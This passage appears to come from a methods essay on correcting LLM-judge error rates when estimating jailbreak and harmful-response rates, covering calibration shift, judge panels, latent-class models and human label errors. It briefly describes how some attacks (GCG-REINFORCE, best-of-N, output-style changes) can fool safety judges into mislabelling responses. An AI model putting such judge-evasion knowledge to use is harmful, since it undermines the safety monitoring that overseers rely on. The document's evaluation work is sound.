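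$$(1-\lambda J)\,(\theta_{\text{calibration}}-\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Plain PPI has a λ of 1 and captures 70% of the change. Weighting by verdict has a λ of 0.59 and captures 41%, so it stays close to the old rate, and PPI++ behaves almost identically. The bias disappears only when λ is 1/J, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ with that weight is algebraically the same as Rogan-Gladen. An evaluator who shares calibration between models therefore can't remove the bias and also keep PPI++'s lower variance.

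Lee and colleagues tested this with the same simulated judge as before (90% sensitivity, 70% specificity). They kept the true rate at 50% in the evaluation set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI and weighting by verdict were biased whenever the two true rates differed. For a calibration rate of 25%, the formula above gives an average estimate of 40% for PPI and 32% for weighting by verdict.

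### How much old labels are worth

Rogan-Gladen's estimate for the retrained model, which uses the 400 old labels, is right on average, but its standard error is 0.95 points when the true rate is 0.5%. About 55 fresh human labels on the retrained model would give the same standard error without a judge. When the true rate is 20%, the standard error is 3.6 points, which about 120 fresh labels would match.

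That can still be a good deal, since the old labels cost nothing more and the evaluator can use them for any number of models. It is a poor deal for a single model with rare failures. (In fairness to the old labels, 55 fresh ones would contain no harmful completion three times out of four, so neither option says much about a rate of 0.5%.)

The ranking by Chen and colleagues, which puts Rogan-Gladen last, doesn't settle the question because it assumes that calibration and evaluation data match. They leave changes in the true rate or in response style to future work. For the retrained model, PPI with the old labels has a standard error of 0.81 points, slightly smaller than Rogan-Gladen's, but its bias of 0.86 points outweighs that advantage.

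### When the judge's error rates change too

Rogan-Gladen has no protection if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs on the new completions. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set to the new data, and let θ be the new true rate. The raw rate on the new data is

$$p=\theta\,(q_1+\Delta q_1)+(1-\theta)(1-q_0-\Delta q_0)$$

The evaluator subtracts the old false-positive rate, 1 − q0, and divides by the old J. Without any changes the result would be θ, so whatever remains is bias:

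$$\text{bias}=\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

Suppose a new attack leaves the true harmful rate at 3.36% but makes the model's harmless answers sound more like compliance, so the judge's specificity falls from 98.3% to 96.3%. The bias in the corrected rate is 0.966 × 2/0.70, or about 2.8 points, so the evaluator reports 6.1% and the attack appears to have nearly doubled the harmful rate. A two-point fall in sensitivity would change the estimate by only 0.1 points.

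Changes larger than two points do happen. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the output could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by as much as 24 points on the same dataset. In the running example, a 24-point fall in sensitivity would make the corrected rate 1.2 points too low at a true rate of 3.36%, and 6.9 points too low at 20%. The paper also found that attacks on the model's output could make some judges label every harmful response safe. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would then be roughly zero whatever the true rate was.

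Sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of completion, so they can also change when the mix of completions changes, even if the judge treats each kind the same way as before. If retraining removes the blatantly harmful answers and leaves hedged ones that the judge tends to miss, sensitivity falls. Lee and colleagues call their assumption mild, though they list response length, style and prompt type among the things that could break it. I think the main reason to doubt that it is mild is that an intervention that lowers the true rate will often change which harmful answers are left.

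Some attacks tend to select responses that a judge wrongly scores as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that one of its attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's score to steer its search, so the search can succeed by finding text that fools the judge. Best-of-N attacks can also select for judge errors, though not by design, when they keep whichever of many responses a judge scores as most harmful. A calibration set drawn from ordinary prompts contains few responses that fool the judge in this way, so it will probably overstate the judge's specificity on responses from these attacks.

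That paper's correction for unconfirmed flags also has a problem, because the share of flags that people confirm depends on the true rate as well as on the judge. In the running example, that share falls from 60% to 18% after retraining, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. So a low share for one attack doesn't show that the attack exploits the judge, because an attack that rarely works would also have a low share.

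### How a ranking reverses

Suppose the true success rate is 5.0% for attack X and 3.4% for attack Y, but Y lowers the judge's specificity by two percentage points. The raw rates are 5.1% for X and 5.9% for Y. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the judge's original error rates gives 5.0% for X and 6.1% for Y, so the weaker attack still appears more successful.

Sharing one calibration set can never repair a reversed order. The false-positive rate cancels when the evaluator subtracts one corrected rate from the other, which leaves

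$$\hat\theta_Y-\hat\theta_X=\frac{\hat p_Y-\hat p_X}{\hat J}$$

The correction only multiplies the raw gap by 1/J. This restores the gap to its proper size if the raw order is right, but makes the mistake look bigger if the order is wrong.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. A positive here is a correct answer. The judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model, but their shared value could differ between models. ΔJ is the difference in the judge's J between the two models.

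The first set of simulations fixed ΔJ at 0.05 and varied the judge's overall quality. Even at moderate values of J, the intervals from Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely, and the problem grew as J fell. The second set held J at 0.3 on the first model and raised ΔJ from zero to 0.3. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw comparison.

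Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately on each model removed most of the bias but left a large variance. PPI++, also calibrated on each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout. As Fiedler acknowledges, these simulations favor model-specific methods because the calibration data always match the evaluation data.

### The MMLU-Pro comparison

The case study used real answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels.

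A random third of the questions was used for calibration and the rest for testing. Shared Rogan-Gladen estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as an evaluator might when a new model has no labels yet. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and Rogan-Gladen with separate calibration used twice as many. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

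| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
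| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

Shared Rogan-Gladen was further from the truth than the raw comparison in all eight rows. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, its 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, wrongly placing Gemma 3 behind Qwen. The judge recognized 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Given those rates and the specificities, the bias formula predicts that shared calibration would underestimate Gemma 3's accuracy by 46 points. The actual estimate was 24.4%, 52 points below the true 76.6%.

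With separate calibration, the Rogan-Gladen interval for biology no longer excluded the true gap, but only because it was so wide, running from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but overstated its size about threefold. Fiedler also ran PPI++ with twice the labels, and three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology lay entirely above the true gap.

Fiedler attributes this to the poor judges. An unlucky split of the questions may also have contributed, since PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration labels when the judge is weak, and all four estimates used the same calibration questions. If those questions happened to suit Gemma 3, every estimate would be too high.

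The raw comparison happened to be almost exactly right in two rows. In law, Mistral Large estimated the models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the errors almost cancelled in the difference.

This study measured accuracy, not safety, and most of its judges were worse than the published safety judges described earlier. Their J values ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, so dividing by J magnified any mismatch more than it would for a judge with a J of 0.7 or 0.8. But an error of a given size matters more when the behavior is rare. A two-point change in specificity can account for most of a reported harmful rate of 3%, though it hardly matters to an accuracy of 75%.

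### What ΔJ can miss

Fiedler recommends trusting a corrected comparison only if J is large enough for each model and ΔJ is close to zero, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Neither condition held in biology, where J was as low as 0.09 for Gemma 3 and the confidence intervals for ΔJ were far from zero.

In math, the second check did not detect the problem. The ΔJ intervals included zero for both judges, yet shared Rogan-Gladen still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

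A more basic difficulty, which follows from the bias formula, is that ΔJ can be zero even when the corrected rate is biased. ΔJ is the sum of the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so it is zero when one rises by as much as the other falls. This happens when the judge flags more of everything on one model, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the two parts of the bias then add up. In the running example, a two-point rise in sensitivity and a two-point fall in specificity would leave ΔJ at zero but make the corrected rate 2.9 points too high.

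The engineering results with Mistral Large come close to this case. The judge's specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for ΔJ, −0.245 to 0.038, included zero, yet shared calibration overestimated Gemma 3's accuracy by about 22 points. The interval for the change in specificity alone, −24.5 to −7.3 points, excluded zero and would have alerted evaluators to the problem. Evaluators should report the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately. The change in specificity matters more when the behavior is rare.

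### Separate error rates for each kind of completion

If the judge's errors depend on something the evaluator can observe, such as the attack type, the language or the length of the response, the evaluator can correct each group separately. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity within each group, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each, and averaging the results weighted by each group's share of the new data. Chen and colleagues sketch an equivalent for PPI-style methods, in which the expected human label depends on the completion's features as well as the judge's verdict.

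Suppose the running example's judge has a specificity of 99% on plain answers and 95% on answers in a disguised format, and 16% of the calibration set is disguised. The overall specificity is then the same 98.3% as before. If half the completions in a new test are disguised, specificity falls to 97%, and a single correction using 98.3% makes the rate about 1.9 points too high. Correcting each group separately removes this bias.

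But the original 400 labels include only about 63 harmless disguised answers. Uncertainty about specificity would by itself give the separate correction a standard error of about 2.0 points, as large as the bias it removes. Dividing 400 labels equally between the two formats would reduce this standard error to 1.2 points. Grouping by attack type or language is therefore worth planning before labeling starts, and only for features that seem likely to matter.

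Grouping can correct for a new mixture of familiar completions, but not for an attack or language missing from the calibration set. The evaluator also has to guess which features affect the judge.

### What fresh labels can detect

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes testing an old calibration on each new model before relying on it. The evaluator first uses labelled data to estimate what human label to expect for each judge score. For a yes-or-no judge, these estimates are the share of flagged completions that are harmful and the share of unflagged completions that are harmful. The evaluator then labels a small fresh sample from the new model and checks whether the labels match the expected ones on average. If they don't, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a rate.

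One study tested whether a calibration carries over to other models, using 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, five model configurations, and GPT-5's scores in place of human labels. The calibration passed for a near-copy of the base model, a stronger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a configuration designed to be unhelpful, whose true scores averaged 0.31 lower than the calibration predicted. This failure was easy to catch because the configuration was built to be bad in a way the judge would misread.

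Given enough labels, the same test would reject the retrained model in the running example, because the old shares predict a harmful rate of 2.2% and the true rate is 0.5%. But Rogan-Gladen would still work, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. An evaluator who plans to use Rogan-Gladen should compare the judge's error rates directly.

Small changes in those rates are hard to detect. With 400 random labels from the old data and 400 from the new, an ordinary test would detect the two-point fall in specificity only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 1,400 labels in each set. The test would detect a 24-point fall in sensitivity only about 25% of the time, because each set of 400 contains only about 13 harmful completions.

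A check on the average can also pass when errors cancel. At a true rate of 50%, if sensitivity and specificity fall by the same amount, Rogan-Gladen's estimate stays unbiased, and the bias appears only when the true rate moves away from 50%. Landesberg and Narayan note that their test guarantees nothing about subgroups, and suggest also checking within bands of the judge's score. For a safety evaluation, checking within groups defined by attack type or language would probably be more useful, though no check covers attacks invented after it was done.

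An evaluator who has the fresh labels often has little reason to go back to the old calibration. In the example with the new attack, 400 fresh random labels might well be too few to detect the fall in specificity. But PPI++ with those labels would estimate the harmful rate with a standard error of about 0.8 points and no bias from the change, whereas the old calibration is off by 2.8 points.

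## What if neither the judges nor the human labels are reliable?

An evaluator who distrusts a judge can run it again or add other judges. This helps only with errors that vary between calls or between judges. Human labels can also be wrong, although the corrections so far have treated them as correct.

### Asking the same judge again

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and measured how well each judge agreed with itself. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.27.

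A majority vote over many calls removes this random variation, but the judge's usual verdict may still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to have a 95% chance of matching the same judge's verdict over 50 calls. This measures only the verdict's stability, since the 50-call verdict may also be wrong.

Suppose the errors in the running example are partly random. Of the 336 harmful completions, the judge always flags 200, never flags 36, and flags each of the other 100 on 40% of calls. Of the 9,664 harmless ones, it always flags 60, flags each of another 500 on 20% of calls, and never flags the rest. A single call per completion then gives the same 240 correct flags and 160 false alarms as before, on average. The table shows the results if the evaluator makes five calls per completion.

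| Rule for flagging a completion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.4% | 98.3% | 4.00% |
| At least one of five calls | 87.0% | 95.9% | 6.88% |
| Majority of five calls | 69.0% | 99.1% | 3.21% |
| All five calls | 59.8% | 99.4% | 2.61% |

The majority vote removes nearly half of the false alarms, but it also lowers sensitivity. The judge flags each of the 100 uncertain harmful completions less than half the time, so a majority vote catches fewer of them than a single call does. With unlimited calls, it would miss all 100. No voting rule can remove the 60 permanent false alarms without also losing the 200 harmful completions that the judge always flags, because both groups receive identical votes.

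Each rule therefore needs its own calibration. If the evaluator took the raw rate from the majority vote but corrected it with the error rates of a single call, Rogan-Gladen would give 2.2%. The same mistake with the "at least one" rule would give 7.5%. Both estimates are worse than the uncorrected 4.00%.

Averaging avoids this problem. If the evaluator records the share of calls that flagged each completion instead of the result of a vote, the average stays at 4.00% however many calls there are, and the error rates of a single call still apply.

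In practice, voting may help very little, because repeated judgments of the same text are strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* simulated a judge with a 15% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate. When repeated judgments were independent, a vote over ten calls was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 86% for one call. At a correlation of 0.5, the vote was right 88.5% of the time, and at 0.9 it was no better than one call.

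### More judging or more responses?

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared the random variation in a judge with that in the system it was judging. They asked three chatbots 120 expert questions about office documents, collected three responses to each question, and had a panel of three judge models grade every response three times. The grading consisted of 5,414 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the response gave a particular figure.

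A chatbot's overall score typically moved by 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points when the panel graded the same responses again, and by 0.25 to 0.45 points when the chatbot answered again. The paper labels these figures variances, but they are standard deviations. For GPT-5.5, which varied most, nine responses graded once each would give a standard error of about 0.16 points, compared with 0.26 for the three responses graded three times each.

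The finding is based on only three responses per question, and the panel's vote had already removed some of the judges' randomness. It also concerns only random variation. The same panel graded everything, so a mistake it made every time would not appear in either figure.

### Panels of different judges

Different models might be expected to make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 tested this by recording where each judge disagreed with a reference label and calculating the correlation between every pair of judges' errors. If k judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average vote has the same variance as that of

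$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. This is the design effect from clustered completions, with judges in place of completions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

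The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and its choice was compared with the preferred response in the published dataset. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench v2, a general test of judges, the average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. On 635 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they were equivalent to 2.9.

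Using judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding small open models to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel can be less accurate. On RewardBench, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

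Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that got the item right appears to have made the same mistake. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The labels probably aren't the main explanation, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

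The figures 2.2 and 3.5 describe the variance of an average vote, not the accuracy of a majority vote, so neither is the number of judges that could replace the panel. To estimate a rate, the evaluator can treat the panel as a single judge with its own sensitivity and specificity, and calibrate its verdicts on human labels. The danger is treating a unanimous panel as a substitute for those labels.

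### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Latent-class models are meant to work without human labels. They treat the true label as unobserved and estimate the true rate and judge error rates that best explain how often the judges agree. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for several observers rating the same cases.

A version by Hui and Walter needs only two tests, provided they are used in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out its assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must make their errors independently once the animal's true condition is fixed. For two judges A and B, the last assumption, called conditional independence, gives

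$$\Pr(\text{both flag})=\theta\,q_1^A q_1^B+(1-\theta)(1-q_0^A)(1-q_0^B)$$

Two judges can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so each population gives three independent numbers and two populations give six. There are also six unknowns: each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the true rate in each population. The evaluator can therefore solve for all six without human labels.

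The method fails when the judges share errors. Suppose two judges, each with the running example's sensitivity and specificity, score both the original model and the retrained one. The table shows what the Hui-Walter equations would give with unlimited data at different levels of correlation between the two judges' verdicts among completions with the same true label.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Original model (true rate 3.36%) | Retrained model (true rate 0.50%) |
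|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4% | 98.3% | 3.36% | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 80.1% | 99.0% | 3.75% | 1.23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 4.00% | 2.00% |

The equations assume that judges agree more often than chance only because they are detecting the truth, so judges that make the same mistakes look accurate. As the correlation between the judges' errors rises, the estimates move away from the true rates and back toward the uncorrected ones. At a correlation of 0.3, which is between the averages in the two panel studies, the estimated rate for the retrained model is more than twice the true rate. The evaluator gets no warning of this, because the six unknowns can fit the six numbers exactly in every row.

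Epidemiologists face this problem with diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different tests often measure the same biomarker, and that ignoring the dependence between them can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. Some models allow for dependence, but the analyst has to know which tests are dependent.

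Treating repeated calls to one judge as separate judges is especially risky. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* fitted a latent-class model of this kind in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points, because it treated the judge's consistency as evidence of accuracy. Adding a parameter for the correlation between calls reduced the typical underestimate but required at least five calls per item. In simulations with very high correlation, most of the bias remained.

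Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method on the panel of nine. It labeled 70.7% of the sentence pairs correctly, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote did, but it beat the majority vote by about a percentage point on another dataset.

Other researchers have tried to relax the assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges explicitly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows errors to depend on each other in any way, and shows that the data then give only a range of possible rates.

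Disagreement between graders can still prove that at least one of them is unreliable. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines 25 comparisons labelled by both GPT-4 and a group of human graders. The counts alone showed that at least one of the two was right less than half the time on some type of answer, whatever the true answers were. The check can't identify which grader is at fault, and it can't detect a mistake that all the graders make.

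A few trusted labels improve the estimate more than a more sophisticated model does. In those of the 42 settings above where the judge did better than chance, labels for a tenth of the items cut the average error in the estimated rate from 12 points to 3. That somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items to have nearly the same mix of true labels as the whole dataset.

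### When people make mistakes

Both Rogan-Gladen and PPI estimate the rate that people would find if they labelled everything. If people make systematic mistakes, the corrected rate includes those mistakes.

Suppose the annotators in the running example recognize every harmful completion but wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones harmful. They would mislabel 97 of the 9,664 harmless completions, which would raise the human rate from 3.36% to 4.33%. More labels would only bring the estimate closer to 4.33%. For the retrained model, the same 1% error would triple the rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Missing harmful completions matters much less here. If annotators overlooked 5% of them, the 3.36% rate would fall by only 0.17 points.

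How good the judge looks depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the people.

| Human mistakes | Judge's measured sensitivity | Judge's measured specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 98.3% | 3.36% |
| 97, unrelated to the judge's | 55.8% | 98.3% | 4.33% |
| 97, all of which the judge also makes | 77.8% | 99.3% | 4.33% |

In the last row, 97 of the judge's 160 false alarms count as correct flags because the human labelers made the same mistakes. The judge's measured J rises from 0.70 to 0.77, and PPI++ gives a narrower interval around the wrong rate. With 1,600 random labels, a typical interval would run from 3.7% to 5.0% and exclude the true rate.

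Human annotators and automated judges could make the same mistakes if the annotators see the judge's verdict before giving their own, if the evaluator adjusted the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the annotators' labels, or if alarming vocabulary misleads both.

A common check is to have someone reread the completions on which the judge and the annotators disagree. This would find almost all the mistakes in the second row of the table and none of those in the third. Rereading everything the annotators called harmful works in both cases and takes little work when the behavior is rare. In a random sample of 400, the annotators would call about 17 completions harmful, roughly four of them wrongly. To find harmful completions that the annotators overlooked, the experts would also have to reread a random sample of those they called harmless.

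### Disagreement about what counts

Two careful people can also give different labels because the rubric allows more than one reading. Rereading doesn't settle such cases, since neither person has made a mistake.

Maple and colleagues measured agreement on harm labels by giving 40 responses to nine reviewers. Agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, though they don't name the statistic. The verdict depends on two scores, one for whether the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In most categories, a response violates the standard if either score is at its maximum. Agreement on these scores was only 0.54 and 0.63. Reviewers can therefore reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they could disagree on more verdicts if the threshold were different. Measurements of agreement on refusals are harder to find, but similar questions arise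 there, such as whether a response that declines and then offers general suggestions counts as a refusal.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or find two answers reasonable but have to pick one. To measure the third, the evaluator can let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option. In the authors' simulations, one rating per item from a task with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings from a task without it.

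They then examined how the third reason affects the choice of judge, using comments that people had rated for toxicity. One answer option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so it was unclear how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the same ratings gave 42% for Sonnet and 100% for Mistral Small.

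### Adjudication, several raters or several rates

Suppose everyone would call 216 of the 10,000 completions harmful, and 40% of people would call each of another 300 harmful. If one randomly chosen person labels each completion, the rate will be 3.36% on average. The other procedures give different rates for the same completions.

| Labelling procedure | Rate |
|---|---|
| One random rater per completion | 3.36% |
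| Majority of three raters | 3.22% |
| Majority of a very large group | 2.16% |
| Harmful if any of three raters says so | 4.51% |
| Two raters, with a strict expert settling disagreements | 2.64% |
| Two raters, with a lenient expert settling disagreements | 4.08% |

Adjudication works well for removing careless errors, and it adds little work because in this example two raters would disagree on only about 1.4% of completions. But on borderline completions, it replaces a range of opinions with one expert's reading. If an ordinary third rater settles the disagreements instead, the result is the same as a majority vote of three raters, with about a third fewer labels.

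Having several people label each completion shows how much they disagree, but it estimates the average rate less efficiently. With human labels alone, 400 completions labelled once give a standard error of 0.90 percentage points, while 133 completions labelled three times give about 1.4. An evaluator could have most completions labelled once and a random subset labelled by several people. Different people should label different completions, since relying on a single strict or lenient rater could put the estimated rate anywhere between 2.16% and 5.16%.

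When the disagreement is about the rubric, the evaluator can report a rate for each reading of it. Maple and colleagues note that some jailbreak studies count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, others require a substantive attempt, and others require the response to achieve the harmful aim. Their standard keeps the scores separate from the rule that turns them into a verdict, so the evaluator can change the threshold without collecting new human labels, but must recalibrate the judge for each threshold. An evaluator who records the finer scores for all 400 calibration completions can recalibrate for every rubric and publish, for example, one rate for any harmful help and another for actionable help.
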